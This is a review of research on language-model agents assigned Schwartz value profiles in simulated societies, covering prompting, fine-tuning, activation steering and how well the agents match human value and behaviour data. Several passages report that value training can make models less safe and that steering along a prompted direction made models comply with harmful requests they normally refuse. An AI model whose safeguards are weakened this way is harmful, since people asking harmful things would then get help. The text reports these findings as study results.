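# Language-model agents with assigned human values in simulated societies

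## What is a value profile, and why give one to a simulated person?

A simulated society is a computer program in which many separate agents share an environment and affect one another while researchers observe the group. In older versions, the agents followed fixed rules or equations. *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation* (Gao, Lan and colleagues, 2023) surveys a newer kind, in which a language model (the sort of software behind ChatGPT) replaces the rules. In each round, the program describes a language-model agent's situation in words, sometimes adds a memory of earlier rounds, and treats the model's reply as a message or an action. Some researchers also give each agent human values, such as concern for others or a taste for power. They use these societies to study cooperation and conflict and, increasingly, to try out rules and policies.

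Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, built a small society of this kind. Twenty-five residents, each run by a language model, work in three factories. Every day a resident picks a factory, takes an equal share of its output, and uses about one unit of resources to stay alive. A resident without enough resources drops out of the population. Residents start with seven to nine units, enough for roughly a week, and they can send one another messages, give resources away, or attack.

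Picture two residents of such a community with six units each, and a neighbour who has half a unit left and will not last another day without help. The researcher has told the first resident to prize benevolence and the second to prize power. Both face the same neighbour and the same arithmetic. If the first gives a unit away and the second keeps everything, the assigned values are the obvious explanation, since nothing else differs. (The second might also give, to gain an ally who owes it something, which is one reason why values are hard to read off a single act.)

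A value profile is the value, or the ranking or weighting of several values, that a researcher assigns to an agent. The instruction that assigns it can be very short. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) assigned a single value with an instruction that began "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power" and added a sentence about status and control.

Suppose the community adopts a rule that any resident with more than five units must give one to a neighbour who has less than one. That is a norm, a rule that permits, requires, forbids or sanctions an action. If a second rule closes the best factory to anyone who refuses, the two rules form a small norm system. To study values and norms together, a researcher fills a society with agents of known values, introduces a norm, and sees whether things go better or worse.

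### Schwartz's circle of values

Most researchers in this field take the values they assign to agents from a theory developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance, and guide people's lives. Values apply more broadly than norms. Benevolence is relevant at work, at home and among friends, while the sharing rule applies only to residents with more than five units.

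Schwartz derived ten basic values from three things every human group has to cope with: its members' bodily needs, the demands of dealing with one another, and the group's survival. The ten values fall into four higher-order groups. The table lists them in their order around a circle, so the values in the last and first rows are also neighbors.

| Higher-order group | Basic value | Goal |
|---|---|---|
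| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Understanding and protecting all people, and nature |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one deals with often |
| Conservation | Conformity | Holding back acts that would upset others or defy expectations |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society |
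| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by society's standards of competence |
| Between self-enhancement and openness | Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Novelty, excitement and challenge |
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for oneself |

The definitions are narrower than the everyday meanings of the words. Benevolence concerns people in one's own circle, while concern for strangers belongs to universalism. A benevolent resident that feeds its neighbour and ignores a stranger across town is therefore behaving as the theory predicts.

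Values that sit close together on the circle have compatible aims, and one act can often serve both. Values on opposite sides conflict. For example, seeking success for oneself tends to get in the way of helping others, and a love of novelty undermines old customs. Schwartz reports that this structure appeared in samples from 67 countries, with more than 64,000 respondents. People differ greatly in which values they put first, but the pattern of conflicts and compatibilities stays much the same. The circle is a continuum, so the borders between the ten values are a matter of convenience, and a later version of the theory divides the circle into 19 narrower values.

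Most acts involve several values, so a person's priorities among them matter more than the importance of any single value. Schwartz gives the example of going to church, which may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. Whether someone goes depends on how they weigh these values against each other. Similarly, the two residents with the hungry neighbour may care equally about benevolence but act differently when a gift would reduce their influence, because one of them values power more than benevolence. If a profile names only one value, the language model has to fill in how the person weighs it against the others.

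### How a questionnaire finds someone's values

The standard test is the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which measures values indirectly. Each item describes a person in a sentence or two, such as someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and respondents mark on a six-point scale how much that person is like them. Respondents who say they are like this person score higher on power. The wording is simple enough that Schwartz could use it with eleven-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel.

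Raw scores are misleading because some people answer "like me" to nearly everything. The usual corrections adjust for each respondent's average answer, most simply by subtracting it. Someone who gives benevolence a 5 and averages 3.5 overall gets a corrected score of 1.5. Someone who gives it a 5 and averages 5 gets zero, because benevolence is no more important to that person than their values are on average. The corrected scores measure a person's priorities among values, which the theory is about.

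The PVQ is somewhat imprecise even with people. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) lists an average reliability of 0.64 for the 40-item version, where 1 would mean that the items for a value agree perfectly. All ten values separated cleanly in 44 percent of the samples Schwartz examined, and at least eight did in 88 percent, with a neighbouring pair merging. When Israeli students took both the PVQ and Schwartz's older survey, their two scores for power correlated at 0.60 and their two scores for conformity at 0.44. We therefore can't reasonably demand that a simulated person score exactly as instructed on all ten values. Mixing up benevolence and power would be a real failure, but mixing up tradition and conformity is an error that also appears in human data.

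### Why not simply assign an age and a job?

Values are a natural thing to vary in a simulation because differences in values are supposed to explain why people in the same situation act differently. Age, occupation and nationality capture only some of these differences. In Schwartz's account, people who share a place in society have similar experiences, which push their priorities in similar directions. But temperament also shapes priorities, as do private experiences such as emigration, trauma or relations with one's parents, so two forty-year-old nurses from the same town may disagree about feeding the neighbour. Values are also easier to vary on their own. A researcher can swap benevolence for power and leave the rest of the agent's description unchanged, whereas a change of nationality may bring many other associations with it.

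The simplest profiles, which give an agent one overriding value, are less realistic. Yehudai and colleagues cite research on human populations in which up to 53 percent of individuals have no single dominant value. An agent with one overriding value therefore represents only some people, and a society made up entirely of such agents has no obvious human counterpart.

### How strongly values predict what people do

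Values fall far short of explaining human behaviour completely, so an agent with the right profile need not follow it every time. *Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003) compared people's values with how often they did things that should express them. Stimulation and tradition related strongly to the matching behaviours; hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction related moderately; and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence related only marginally.

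Benevolence is among the values most weakly correlated with behaviour, though much of the work on simulated societies is about helping and sharing. Bardi and Schwartz suggest that norms are the reason. When everyone expects a certain behaviour, people do it whether or not they care about the value behind it, which weakens the correlation. In a simulation that tests norms, residents who prize power should therefore share too once the community has a strong sharing rule, and the link between value and action should weaken. If agents keep acting on their profiles regardless of the rule, the simulation is a poor model of people.

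*Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) reports how strongly people's values correlate with what they do. The researchers asked 703 people in Poland how often they had performed each of 209 everyday acts, from washing dishes to betting on sports, and gave them a revised PVQ that measures the 19 narrower values. Most correlations between a value and a single act were quite weak, on a scale from −1 to 1 where zero means no relation. The highest included tradition with listening to religious programmes (0.37), independence of thought with buying books (0.32), and hedonism with getting drunk (0.26). The desire to dominate others correlated at 0.13 with attending a town meeting. Giving money to charity had practically no relation to either of the two benevolence values (−0.01 for both), and neither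 did volunteering.

Sets of acts correlated with values more strongly than single acts did. When Skimina and colleagues combined the ten acts that correlated most with each value, the correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.45, with a mean of 0.32. Squaring that mean shows that about a tenth of the differences between people in these acts is associated with the value. This may slightly overstate the link, because the researchers picked the ten acts after seeing the results. But the original 209 acts weren't chosen as likely expressions of values, which biases the estimate in the opposite direction.

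The gap between single acts and bundles makes sense if a value is a disposition. Skimina and colleagues argue that someone who prizes benevolence is quicker to notice occasions for it but does not act benevolently on every one. One refusal to share is therefore weak evidence about a person's or an agent's values, much weaker than a month of refusals.

Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, found that the link between a value and behaviour is stronger in people who consider the value more important. Averages also hide this difference. An agent told to value power "greatly" should therefore be compared with people who care intensely about power, and a figure like 0.32 may be too low for that comparison.

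The direction of the effects is better established than their size. *The motivation and inhibition of breaking the rules*, which covers 107,087 people and behaviour both in the laboratory and in real life, links self-enhancement values to more unethical conduct and links both self-transcendence and conservation values to less. In *Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours*, Joyal-Desmarais, Euh and colleagues (2024) used data on 176,216 people in 78 countries and found that concern for others generally went with more helping and less harm. A focus on oneself, which in their scheme includes the power motive, tended to go with more harm but also with more helping, so a power-seeking resident that never gives anything away would be unrealistic. The link between self-focus and helping varied a good deal from country to country.

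Much of this evidence consists of people's own reports of their values and behaviour, so it may overstate how consistent people are. It still provides a usable standard for agents. An agent's assigned values should influence its behaviour in the same directions as they do in people, with opposing values having opposite effects. This influence should be visible over many choices but leave plenty of room for circumstances and norms, because an agent that always followed its profile would not behave like a person.

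### Values as motive and as yardstick

In Schwartz's account, people use values both to choose their own actions and to judge actions, policies and other people. A norm test involves both uses, and they are easy to confuse.

The agents' values act as motives, affecting whether a resident obeys the sharing rule, looks for a way around it, or attacks a neighbour who has just received a gift. Values can also be the standard by which someone judges the rule. Someone who judges by benevolence will ask whether the neighbours got fed, while someone who judges by self-direction will object that the rule takes a choice away from the residents who have plenty. Since opposite values conflict, few rules will do well by all ten, and anyone who combines these judgements into a score must first decide which values count and how much. The standard can also come from outside the theory. Zhang and colleagues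 rate their communities chiefly by how much of the population survives over time.

Using the same value to define the agents and to score the outcome can mislead a researcher who doesn't notice the overlap. A researcher might fill a community with benevolent agents, introduce a sharing rule, and score the result by benevolence. The score would be high, but these agents might have shared just as much without the rule. To measure the rule's effect, the researcher has to run the same community without it and compare the scores. It would also help to repeat the test on agents with other value profiles, using the same measure, since a rule that works only among agents who already agree with it changes little.

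A norm test of this sort therefore depends on a chain: assigned value, expressed value, action, collective outcome, and verdict on the norm. The researcher assigns a value such as benevolence, and the agent's questionnaire answers and messages then express some value, which may not be the assigned one. Next the agent acts, and its actions may follow only loosely from the value it expressed, as people's can. The actions of all twenty-five residents together produce an outcome, such as a stable community or a starving one, which may not resemble what any of them was aiming at. Finally, someone judges the norm good or bad by comparing the outcome with a standard. An error early in the chain may not be visible in the verdict. For example, if the language model behind every resident tends to share regardless of its instructions, the sharing rule will appear to succeed even in a community of residents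 assigned to value power.

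## How is a value profile given to a language-model agent?

A researcher can assign a value to an agent by describing the value in the text that the model receives, which leaves the model itself unchanged. Other methods intervene in the model, by retraining it on examples or by altering its internal calculations while it runs. The agent keeps the model's own tendencies if the method is too weak, and exaggerates the assigned value if it is too strong. Either problem can affect the later judgment of a norm.

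### Describing the value in words

In value prompting, the researcher describes a value in the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers, and does not change the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Yehudai and colleagues took their descriptions from Schwartz's published definitions. Their instruction for power opens with a sentence about greatly valuing power and continues: "You value social status and prestige, and control or dominance over people and resources." The model then answers a questionnaire item or makes a choice about money.

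When Yehudai and colleagues gave the models only the name of a value, without the description, the expected conflicts between opposing values appeared only in part. They also tried replacing the description with a completed PVQ, so that the model had to infer the value from the answers. They then correlated each model's links between values and behaviour with the links found in people. The correlation averaged 0.59 with the description and 0.42 with the questionnaire, but the models differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better with the questionnaire, while Qwen3-235B, a larger model, fell from 0.56 to 0.17.

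In their factory community, Zhang and colleagues used prompts to emphasise each of the ten values in a "with" condition and play it down in a "without" condition. A further set of runs left the model's own tendencies alone. Each resident received a daily description of its own state, which included the value alongside its resources and workplace, so the instruction stayed among the recent messages.

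The two conditions are asymmetric. A resident "without benevolence" has no instruction to seek power, and the model has to fill in what such a person does care about. A model that already leans towards benevolence also has much more room to shift away from it than further towards it. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the PVQ and a second test to measure how far each prompt had shifted the model's values.

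### How much the wording and the language matter

Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro (2025), in *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust*, compared eight versions of a value prompt on three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some versions addressed the model in the second person ("You are a person attributing extremely more importance to power"), and others introduced the answers that followed as coming from such a person. Some also defined the value. The researchers put the instruction either in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions for a whole conversation, or at the start of the user's message. They ran everything in English and Japanese, and gave each model the 40 PVQ items 50 times.

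Their controllability score rescales the six-point answers to run from 0 to 1, then subtracts one average from another:

controllability = average score on items for the assigned value − average score on all other items

Suppose an agent assigned the value of power rates every power item 6 and averages 2 on the rest. The rescaled averages are 1 and 0.2, so the score is 0.8. A score of zero means the agent rates the assigned value no higher than the others. Sakamoto and colleagues averaged the score over all ten values, so a model's existing bias towards some values does little to inflate the result.

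Gemini had the highest scores in both languages:

| Position of the instruction | Form | Definition | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Second person | Yes | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| System prompt | Second person | No | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| System prompt | Third person | Yes | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| System prompt | Third person | No | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| User's message | Second person | Yes | 0.81 | 0.70 |
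| User's message | Second person | No | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Average | | | 0.77 | 0.58 |

Much of the gap between the languages comes from the third-person prompts. With second-person prompts, Gemini's average drops from 0.78 in English to 0.66 in Japanese; with third-person prompts, it drops from 0.74 to 0.41. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute the gap to training data that is mostly English. Someone who ran the same community in both languages would get residents with weaker values in Japanese, and could easily mistake this for a cultural difference.

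No prompt wording was best for every model. GPT-4o did better with prompts in the third person, and definitions made almost no difference to its results. All three models expressed the four higher-order groups more easily than the ten separate values. Newer models may well score higher, but a researcher still has to test a prompt on the model and in the language that the simulation will use.

The score shows whether the agent adopted its assigned value, but past some point a higher score makes the agent less believable as a person. To score 1, an agent assigned benevolence would have to identify completely with every benevolence item and reject every other value, including universalism, which is next to benevolence on Schwartz's circle. Hardly anyone has values that one-sided.

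Some combinations of model and prompt have no score because Sakamoto and colleagues dropped any combination in which a tenth or more of the items got no valid answer in the first round. They attribute these failures to refusals. For the ten values, 8 of the 24 combinations are blank in English and 14 in Japanese. GPT-4o answered under all eight prompts in English but only three in Japanese. The researchers conjecture that models have absorbed a Japanese habit of avoiding blunt assertions. This can't explain all the failures, because Claude failed under six of the eight prompts in English as well.

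### Profiles with more than one value

A single-value prompt keeps an experiment simple, but many people have no single dominant value. Yehudai and colleagues tried leaving these people out of a simulated population, spreading them evenly over the ten single-value agents, and representing them with the model given no value instruction. The last option brought the relations among values closest to human data on average, though not by much. It scored about 83 on a 100-point scale, compared with 79 for a population with equal shares of all ten values.

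An uninstructed model is a poor stand-in for someone with balanced priorities, because it already has leanings. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, found that three open models favoured universalism over power, and self-direction over security, before anyone steered them. A mixture of agents that each pursue a single value can also match a population's averages even if no agent in it resembles a person. This may not matter in a survey, where respondents don't affect one another, but residents of a community have to deal with particular neighbours. A town where each resident pursues only one of ten values may break down for reasons that no real town would face.

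A prompt can also state a full profile, for instance as a number for each value. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*, tried this on a small scale with two values. GPT-4o played a computer professional after a long, stressful day, with self-direction fixed at 0.9 and hedonism set between 0.2 and 0.6. It could go to the gym, have a late meal, go home to sleep or meet friends at a bar. The model chose the gym almost every time when hedonism was 0.5 or lower, and in 93 percent of trials when it was 0.6.

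The researchers had no human data for this scenario and judged that tired people would often rest. But raising the weight on hedonism from 0.2 to 0.5 barely changed the model's choice, which suggests, even without a human comparison, that the model considered only the value with the larger weight. Writing a ranking into a prompt doesn't guarantee that the agent will make trade-offs according to it.

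### Building profiles from real people

Another way to get a believable mixture of values is to copy one from a real person. The World Values Survey (WVS), a large international survey, contains hundreds of answers from each respondent. The simplest method is to paste the questions and answers into the prompt, or to rewrite each answer as a statement such as "I don't believe in life after death". The model then has to infer how this long list of separate answers fits together.

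In *ExpertIVS*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) have language models do this interpretation beforehand. They use 14 "sociological experts", all the same model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) with different instructions. One covers background facts such as age and occupation. The other 13 each cover one of the survey's own categories, such as religion, migration, trust or corruption, rather than one of Schwartz's ten values. Each expert receives a respondent's answers in its area and writes a short passage about the beliefs behind them. The combined passages become the agent's system prompt.

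Wang and colleagues built agents for 480 respondents from 12 countries and had the agents answer the same survey the respondents had taken. About 91 percent of the agents' answers fell in the right range. This mostly tests how much information the profiles kept, because the experts had written them from the respondents' answers. The score was lowest for economic values, at 78 percent, perhaps because prose blurs fine gradations between, say, efficiency and fairness.

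In the harder test, the profile left out one area, and the agent had to infer the missing answers from the rest. Accuracy fell to 57.4 percent, compared with 52.1 percent for the method that turns each answer into a statement. The advantage varied by country, from nearly 14 percentage points in Britain to almost nothing in Egypt. The 57 percent figure is more relevant to a norm test because no survey respondent has given an opinion on the sharing rule in the factory community, so the agent has to extrapolate and, on this evidence, would often be wrong.

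*ValueSim* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2025) turns survey answers into a life story. A model sorts 232 of a respondent's answers by theme and writes them into a narrative addressed to "you", with instructions to keep every fact. To predict the respondent's answer to a new question, *ValueSim* uses three separate prompts, one emphasizing reasoning, one emotion, and one habits and circumstances. Each produces a predicted answer with an explanation, and a final prompt reconciles the three.

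Du and colleagues tested the system on 100 respondents with four models. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, predicted 50 percent of the held-out answers exactly, compared with 44 percent when it received all the raw answers and 47 percent when it received only the three most relevant ones, selected by a search. Chance would give 19 percent. Accuracy rose as the profile included more answers, but the gains slowed after about a hundred.

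The story itself may account for little of the improvement. When Du and colleagues removed it and kept the three-part reasoning, exact accuracy rose by about one percentage point in two models and fell by roughly five and seven points in the other two. Including the story did reduce the average size of the error in all four models, though only slightly in Llama. Du and colleagues also warn that a story may contain invented or distorted details. In a long simulation, an invented bereavement or bankruptcy could affect everything the agent does.

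Researchers also have less control with profiles from real people than with a two-sentence prompt. A respondent's concern for others is reflected in their answers about family, trust, religion and migration, so changing only some of those answers would make the profile incoherent.

### Training values into the model

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on chosen examples, which changes its weights. *From Values to Opinions* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2023) applied an early version for Schwartz's values, the Value Injection Method, to LLaMA-7B, a small open model. The method starts from a full profile of ten scores between 1 and 6 and trains the model on arguments about public issues, each labelled with the values it expresses.

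One of the method's two training tasks teaches the model which arguments a person with the profile would make. For example, a profile might score 4.2 for tradition and 2.1 for benevolence, and an argument might appeal to both. The method compares the lower score, 2.1, with a threshold, because it assumes people won't make an argument that rests on a value they care little about. If the threshold is 3, the model learns to reply "I would not say" followed by the argument. If both scores were above 3, it would learn to reply "I would say" instead.

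In the other task, the model learns to rate how much an argument is like the person, using the PVQ's six-point scale. Fractional scores are rounded probabilistically, so a 5.2 becomes a 5 in 80 percent of cases and a 6 in the rest. This keeps some of the variation that a single fixed answer would remove.

To get realistic targets, Kang and colleagues grouped the profiles of 54,763 Europeans into 100 clusters and added the averages of 28 countries. They trained a separate model for each of the 128 profiles. These models matched their targets on the PVQ much more closely than prompted models did, including the far larger ChatGPT. But most of the gain came from training on the rating task, which closely resembles the PVQ. Training on arguments alone barely beat a long prompt.

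Having to train a new model for each profile is a serious drawback for simulated societies. Twenty-five residents with different profiles would need 25 rounds of training, plus another each time a profile changed. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) describes a lighter approach, which is to train a model directly on value-survey ratings and then check whether the change carries over to unseen survey questions and to tests of behaviour.

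The Context-Value-Action design avoids the problem by making the profile an input, so one trained model can play many people. Zhang, Sun and colleagues assembled about 1.1 million records of what 15,571 people did on the review site Yelp, the forum Reddit and the location service Foursquare. They used a language-model tool to infer scores on Schwartz's ten values from such records. Training and use then go as follows:

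1. In supervised training, the model receives a situation and a value profile and learns to reproduce what the person really did.
2. For preference training, the model generates several candidate actions. It learns to favour the one whose wording is most similar to the real person's text over the one whose wording is least similar.
3. A separate model, the verifier, learns to score how well an action fits the situation and the profile. It can weight the same values differently in different situations, so hedonism may count for more after a long working day.
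4. When the agent has to act, the first model proposes several actions and the verifier picks the one with the highest score.

The verifier is separate because a model that checks its own proposals may approve exaggerated ones. Zhang, Sun and colleagues found that extra rounds of prompted self-checking made simulated populations more extreme and less varied, while their own design produced a spread of values close to that of the real users.

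The verifier's training examples, like those in the second step, rank candidates by their linguistic similarity to the real text. But a Reddit comment can reuse most of another comment's words and take the opposite side, so a high score may reflect a familiar writing style more than a good match with the person's values.

Training can also have effects the researcher did not intend. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) reports that training a model on even positive or neutral values can make it less safe or make it present itself as more human-like. Zhang and colleagues, who built the factory community, also cite work by Choi and colleagues (2025) on correlations between a single model's values and its safety. If residents trained to value achievement attack their neighbours more often, the value may be responsible, or the training may have weakened the model's safeguards.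 Training the same model on a similar amount of unrelated material would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Steering the model from inside

While a language model produces text, each of its layers holds a long list of numbers, called activations, that represents the text so far. Activation steering changes these numbers directly. Researchers collect activations from many passages that express a value and many that don't, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction associated with the value. During use, they add a multiple of it to the activations at one layer:

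steered activations = original activations + strength × value direction

The prompt and the weights stay the same, and a negative strength pushes the model away from the value. Liscio and colleagues used a variant suited to Schwartz's circle, in which they subtracted the average for one value from the average for its opposite, such as power from universalism. Adjusting a single strength setting then moves the model toward one value and away from the other.

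Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, found that stronger steering raised PVQ scores for the target value but lowered scores on a test of general knowledge. They chose the strongest steering that lowered the test score by less than five points. Liscio and colleagues found that, over a conversation, steered models drifted back towards their original leanings less than prompted models did, but that steering in one direction could make the replies incoherent. Steering also requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model such as GPT-4o, which was used for the factory community.

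Han and colleagues used steering to test whether a value that a model expresses unprompted has the same basis inside the model as a value it expresses on instruction. They took 26,334 opening questions from real conversations with chatbots, collected answers with and without a value prompt, and computed a direction for every value from each set of answers. Both kinds of direction raised the target value in Qwen2.5-7B, the main model they studied. Averaged over five languages, the increase on the PVQ's six-point scale was 1.7 points with the unprompted direction and 2.2 with the prompted one.

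The prompted and unprompted directions for a value partly overlapped, and the shared part seems to represent the value's meaning. When Han and colleagues plotted the shared directions for all ten values, the values clustered by higher-order group, roughly as they do on Schwartz's circle. The differences between the prompted and unprompted directions did not cluster this way.

The part found only in unprompted answers was associated with more varied wording. It responded to broad cues, such as effort and setbacks for achievement, even where nobody had mentioned the value. By itself, it raised PVQ scores by only half a point, while the part found only in prompted answers raised them by 1.6 points. The prompted part also pointed in a similar direction for all ten values, which suggests that much of it is not specific to any one value. Han and colleagues interpret it as a general readiness to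 follow instructions, because steering along it made models more compliant with unrelated instructions and with harmful requests that they would normally refuse.

This could distort a test of norms. A resident told to value power might obey the sharing rule because the value prompt has made the model more obedient in general, and an observer would then wrongly attribute the obedience to the rule. Han and colleagues did not study societies of agents, so the size of any such effect is unknown. With an open model, a researcher could check for it by running the community twice, once with value prompts and once with steering along the shared directions only. If the residents obeyed the rule much less in the second run, some of the norm's apparent success in the first run would have come from the value prompts.

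## Do the agents answer questionnaires as people with those values do?

Prompting a model to hold a value raises its questionnaire score for that value. But people who prize power also differ from others in their other values, their politics and how they treat strangers. Simulated residents need to show these differences too, because the result of testing a sharing rule, for example, depends on attitudes that aren't in the prompt.

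The best evidence that prompted models answer questionnaires as people with the same values do comes from Yehudai and colleagues, who asked seven models, from the older Flan-T5-XXL to Qwen3-235B, more than five million questions. In the first experiment, the models answered yes or no to statements about politics, religion, ethics and personality. Models prompted with conservation or self-enhancement values agreed with conservative political statements more often than models prompted with self-transcendence or openness values, which fits research on people.

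### From correlations to a map

For the main test, the models took the 40-item PVQ under each of the ten value prompts, 100 times per prompt. Yehudai and colleagues then mixed the answers into five simulated populations. Besides equal shares of the ten values and the three treatments of people with no dominant value described earlier, they tried a mixture that gave more weight to the prompts that best reproduced the human pattern. The comparison with people has four steps:

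1. Compute the correlation between every pair of values across the simulated respondents. If those who score high on power tend to score low on universalism, that pair gets a negative number. Ten values give a 10-by-10 table with 45 distinct pairs.
2. Turn the table into a map by multidimensional scaling, which places ten points on a plane so that values with high correlations lie close together and values with negative correlations lie far apart. Human data produce a rough circle.
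3. Lay the model's map over the human one. A map of this kind has no natural top, centre or size, so a procedure called Procrustes alignment shifts, rotates and resizes it until the squared distances between matching points are as small as possible.
4. Measure the mismatch that remains, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtract it from 1:

similarity = 1 − remaining disparity

Ten randomly scattered points would score somewhat above zero, because the alignment always finds the best rotation, but far below 0.8. Averaged over the five mixtures, the seven models scored between 0.74 and 0.87, and individual results ranged from 0.71 to 0.88. Every model produced a recognisable circle, and larger models did not consistently score higher.

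Most of the small advantage of the mixture with unprompted models remains without those models. Spreading the 53 percent of people with no dominant value evenly over the ten prompts gives 0.82, which is almost as high. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that unprompted models resemble the people they replace. It compared 106 models with about 95,000 WVS respondents and found that the models' values clustered at or beyond the edge of the human range. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less in their answers than the most uniform national group of people. A simulated population can therefore match the human map even if half its members are nearly identical.

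### How one named value determines the rest

Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, had already found that the circle depends on giving the model a value to start from. They gave six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, a 57-item version of the PVQ that measures the 19 narrower values. They used five types of prompt. One contained only the questionnaire's instructions. Three others added a title and surname; a random age, gender, job and hobby; or a short character sketch that the model had written. The fifth, the "value anchor", asked the model to answer as a person devoted to one goal, such as "protecting the natural environment from destruction or pollution". Each model answered 300 times per prompt at each of two randomness settings.

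The human data came from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. The squared difference between the model's map and the human map ranged from 0.42 to 0.92 with the bare instructions and from 0.10 to 0.23 with the value anchor. Results for the other prompts mostly fell in between, though a few combinations of model and prompt did about as well as the anchor. GPT-4 gave especially odd answers without a persona. Among the 19 values, it ranked obedience to rules first, where people rank it 16th, and caring for people close to oneself 18th, where people rank it first.

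Rozen and colleagues also worked out why the anchor helps. A model gives the anchored value the highest score, gives its neighbours on the circle slightly lower scores, and goes on lowering the scores towards the opposite side. In five of the six models, the scores followed a sine curve. Such a curve is enough to produce the whole map. Suppose each value has an angle on the circle, and an agent with its anchor at angle *a* scores the value at angle *b* as follows:

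score = average + strength × cos(*a* − *b*)

If the population's anchors are spread evenly around the circle, the correlation between the values at angles *b* and *c* is:

correlation = cos(*b* − *c*)

Values 30 degrees apart then correlate at 0.87, values 90 degrees apart at zero, and opposite values at −1. The strength of the preference cancels out, so weak and strong preferences produce the same map. To pass the test, a model only has to judge how close each described goal is to the goal in its prompt. A population that followed the formula exactly would also be unrealistically regular, because it would contain nobody who both loves power and really cares about humanity.

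Hyland, Newsham and Prince, in *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz’s Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o-mini two personas for each of the ten values. They built one from three words describing the value, such as freedom, creativity and independence for self-direction, and a reversed one from words with the opposite sense. They ran each persona 300 times, along with a neutral one. Every persona built from a value's own words scored higher on that value than the neutral persona, and every reversed persona scored lower.

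The reversed personas also took on the values opposite the negated ones on the circle. Negating stimulation or self-direction produced answers like those of the conformity and tradition personas, and negating benevolence or universalism produced answers like those of the power persona. In the factory community, the model may therefore turn a resident "without benevolence" into a power-seeker, whereas a person who cares little about benevolence might just be indifferent.

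Security was the exception in the comparison with people. The reversed security persona still scored above the human median on personal safety, and the forward persona scored below it on the safety of society. Hyland and colleagues suggest that the security prompts may have worked poorly, or that the model gives security less weight than people do.

They also found that a model's consistency depends on what its prompt contains. When GPT-4o-mini answered all 57 items in a single prompt, without a value persona, its answers had acceptable internal consistency on 16 of the 19 values. When each item came in a separate prompt, none of the values met that standard. Scores on the three items for a value no longer rose and fell together from run to run, presumably because the model's other answers were not in the prompt. An agent in a long simulation makes many separate decisions, so its value profile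 probably has to be in the prompt for each one.

### Values and reported behaviour

Yehudai and colleagues also asked whether the models' values are linked to behaviour in the same way as people's values. They gave the models five further questionnaires and correlated each value with each behaviour. They then correlated the resulting table with the matching table from human studies. A score of 1 means the two tables have the same pattern.

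| Questionnaire | What respondents report | People in the comparison | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired charity game | Whether they would keep 15 shekels, or give them to a partner and trigger an equal gift to charity | 46 Israeli business students | 0.78 |
| Everyday behaviour | How often they did each of 85 things in the past year | Adults and students in four countries | 0.73 |
| Big Five | Their personality, in 60 statements | 246 Israeli psychology students | 0.64 |
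| Donation causes | How likely they are to give to nine kinds of cause | 1,318 Australian and American donors | 0.45 |
| Prosocialness | How often they help, share and care for others | 585 young Italian adults | 0.39 |

The overall average is just under 0.6. Agreement on behaviour looks weaker than agreement on the relations among values, though this score and the one for the maps aren't strictly comparable. Agreement is weakest for prosocialness, the questionnaire closest to what happens in a community with a sharing rule. On that questionnaire, Llama-3-8B showed no agreement with people (−0.04). The best result, for the charity game, is based on only 46 students, and a correlation from a group that small can easily be off by 0.15.

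A good map of values also does little to predict whether a model will get the links to behaviour right. With unprompted models in the mixture, Mixtral-8x7B had the second-best map of the seven models, at 0.87, but the second-worst agreement on behaviour, at about 0.52. GPT-OSS-20B had the worst map and the third-best agreement on behaviour. Agreement on behaviour was slightly better with equal shares of the ten values than with unprompted models in the mixture.

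Because the behaviour score is a correlation, it compares the pattern of links between values and acts but not their strength. If power correlated with giving at −0.2 in people and −0.8 in a model, and every other link in the model were also four times too strong, the model would still get a perfect score. This is a serious gap, because values account for only about a tenth of the differences in what people do, even for sets of acts chosen to match the value. A community of residents could pass the test while following their profiles much more closely than people follow their own values.

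### Simulating particular countries and minorities

Simulating a particular country also requires the right average answers and the right amount of disagreement. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues tried to get both from value profiles in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*. They used the Inglehart–Welzel framework instead of Schwartz's theory. The framework summarises WVS answers on two scales, from traditional to secular-rational values and from a concern with survival to self-expression.

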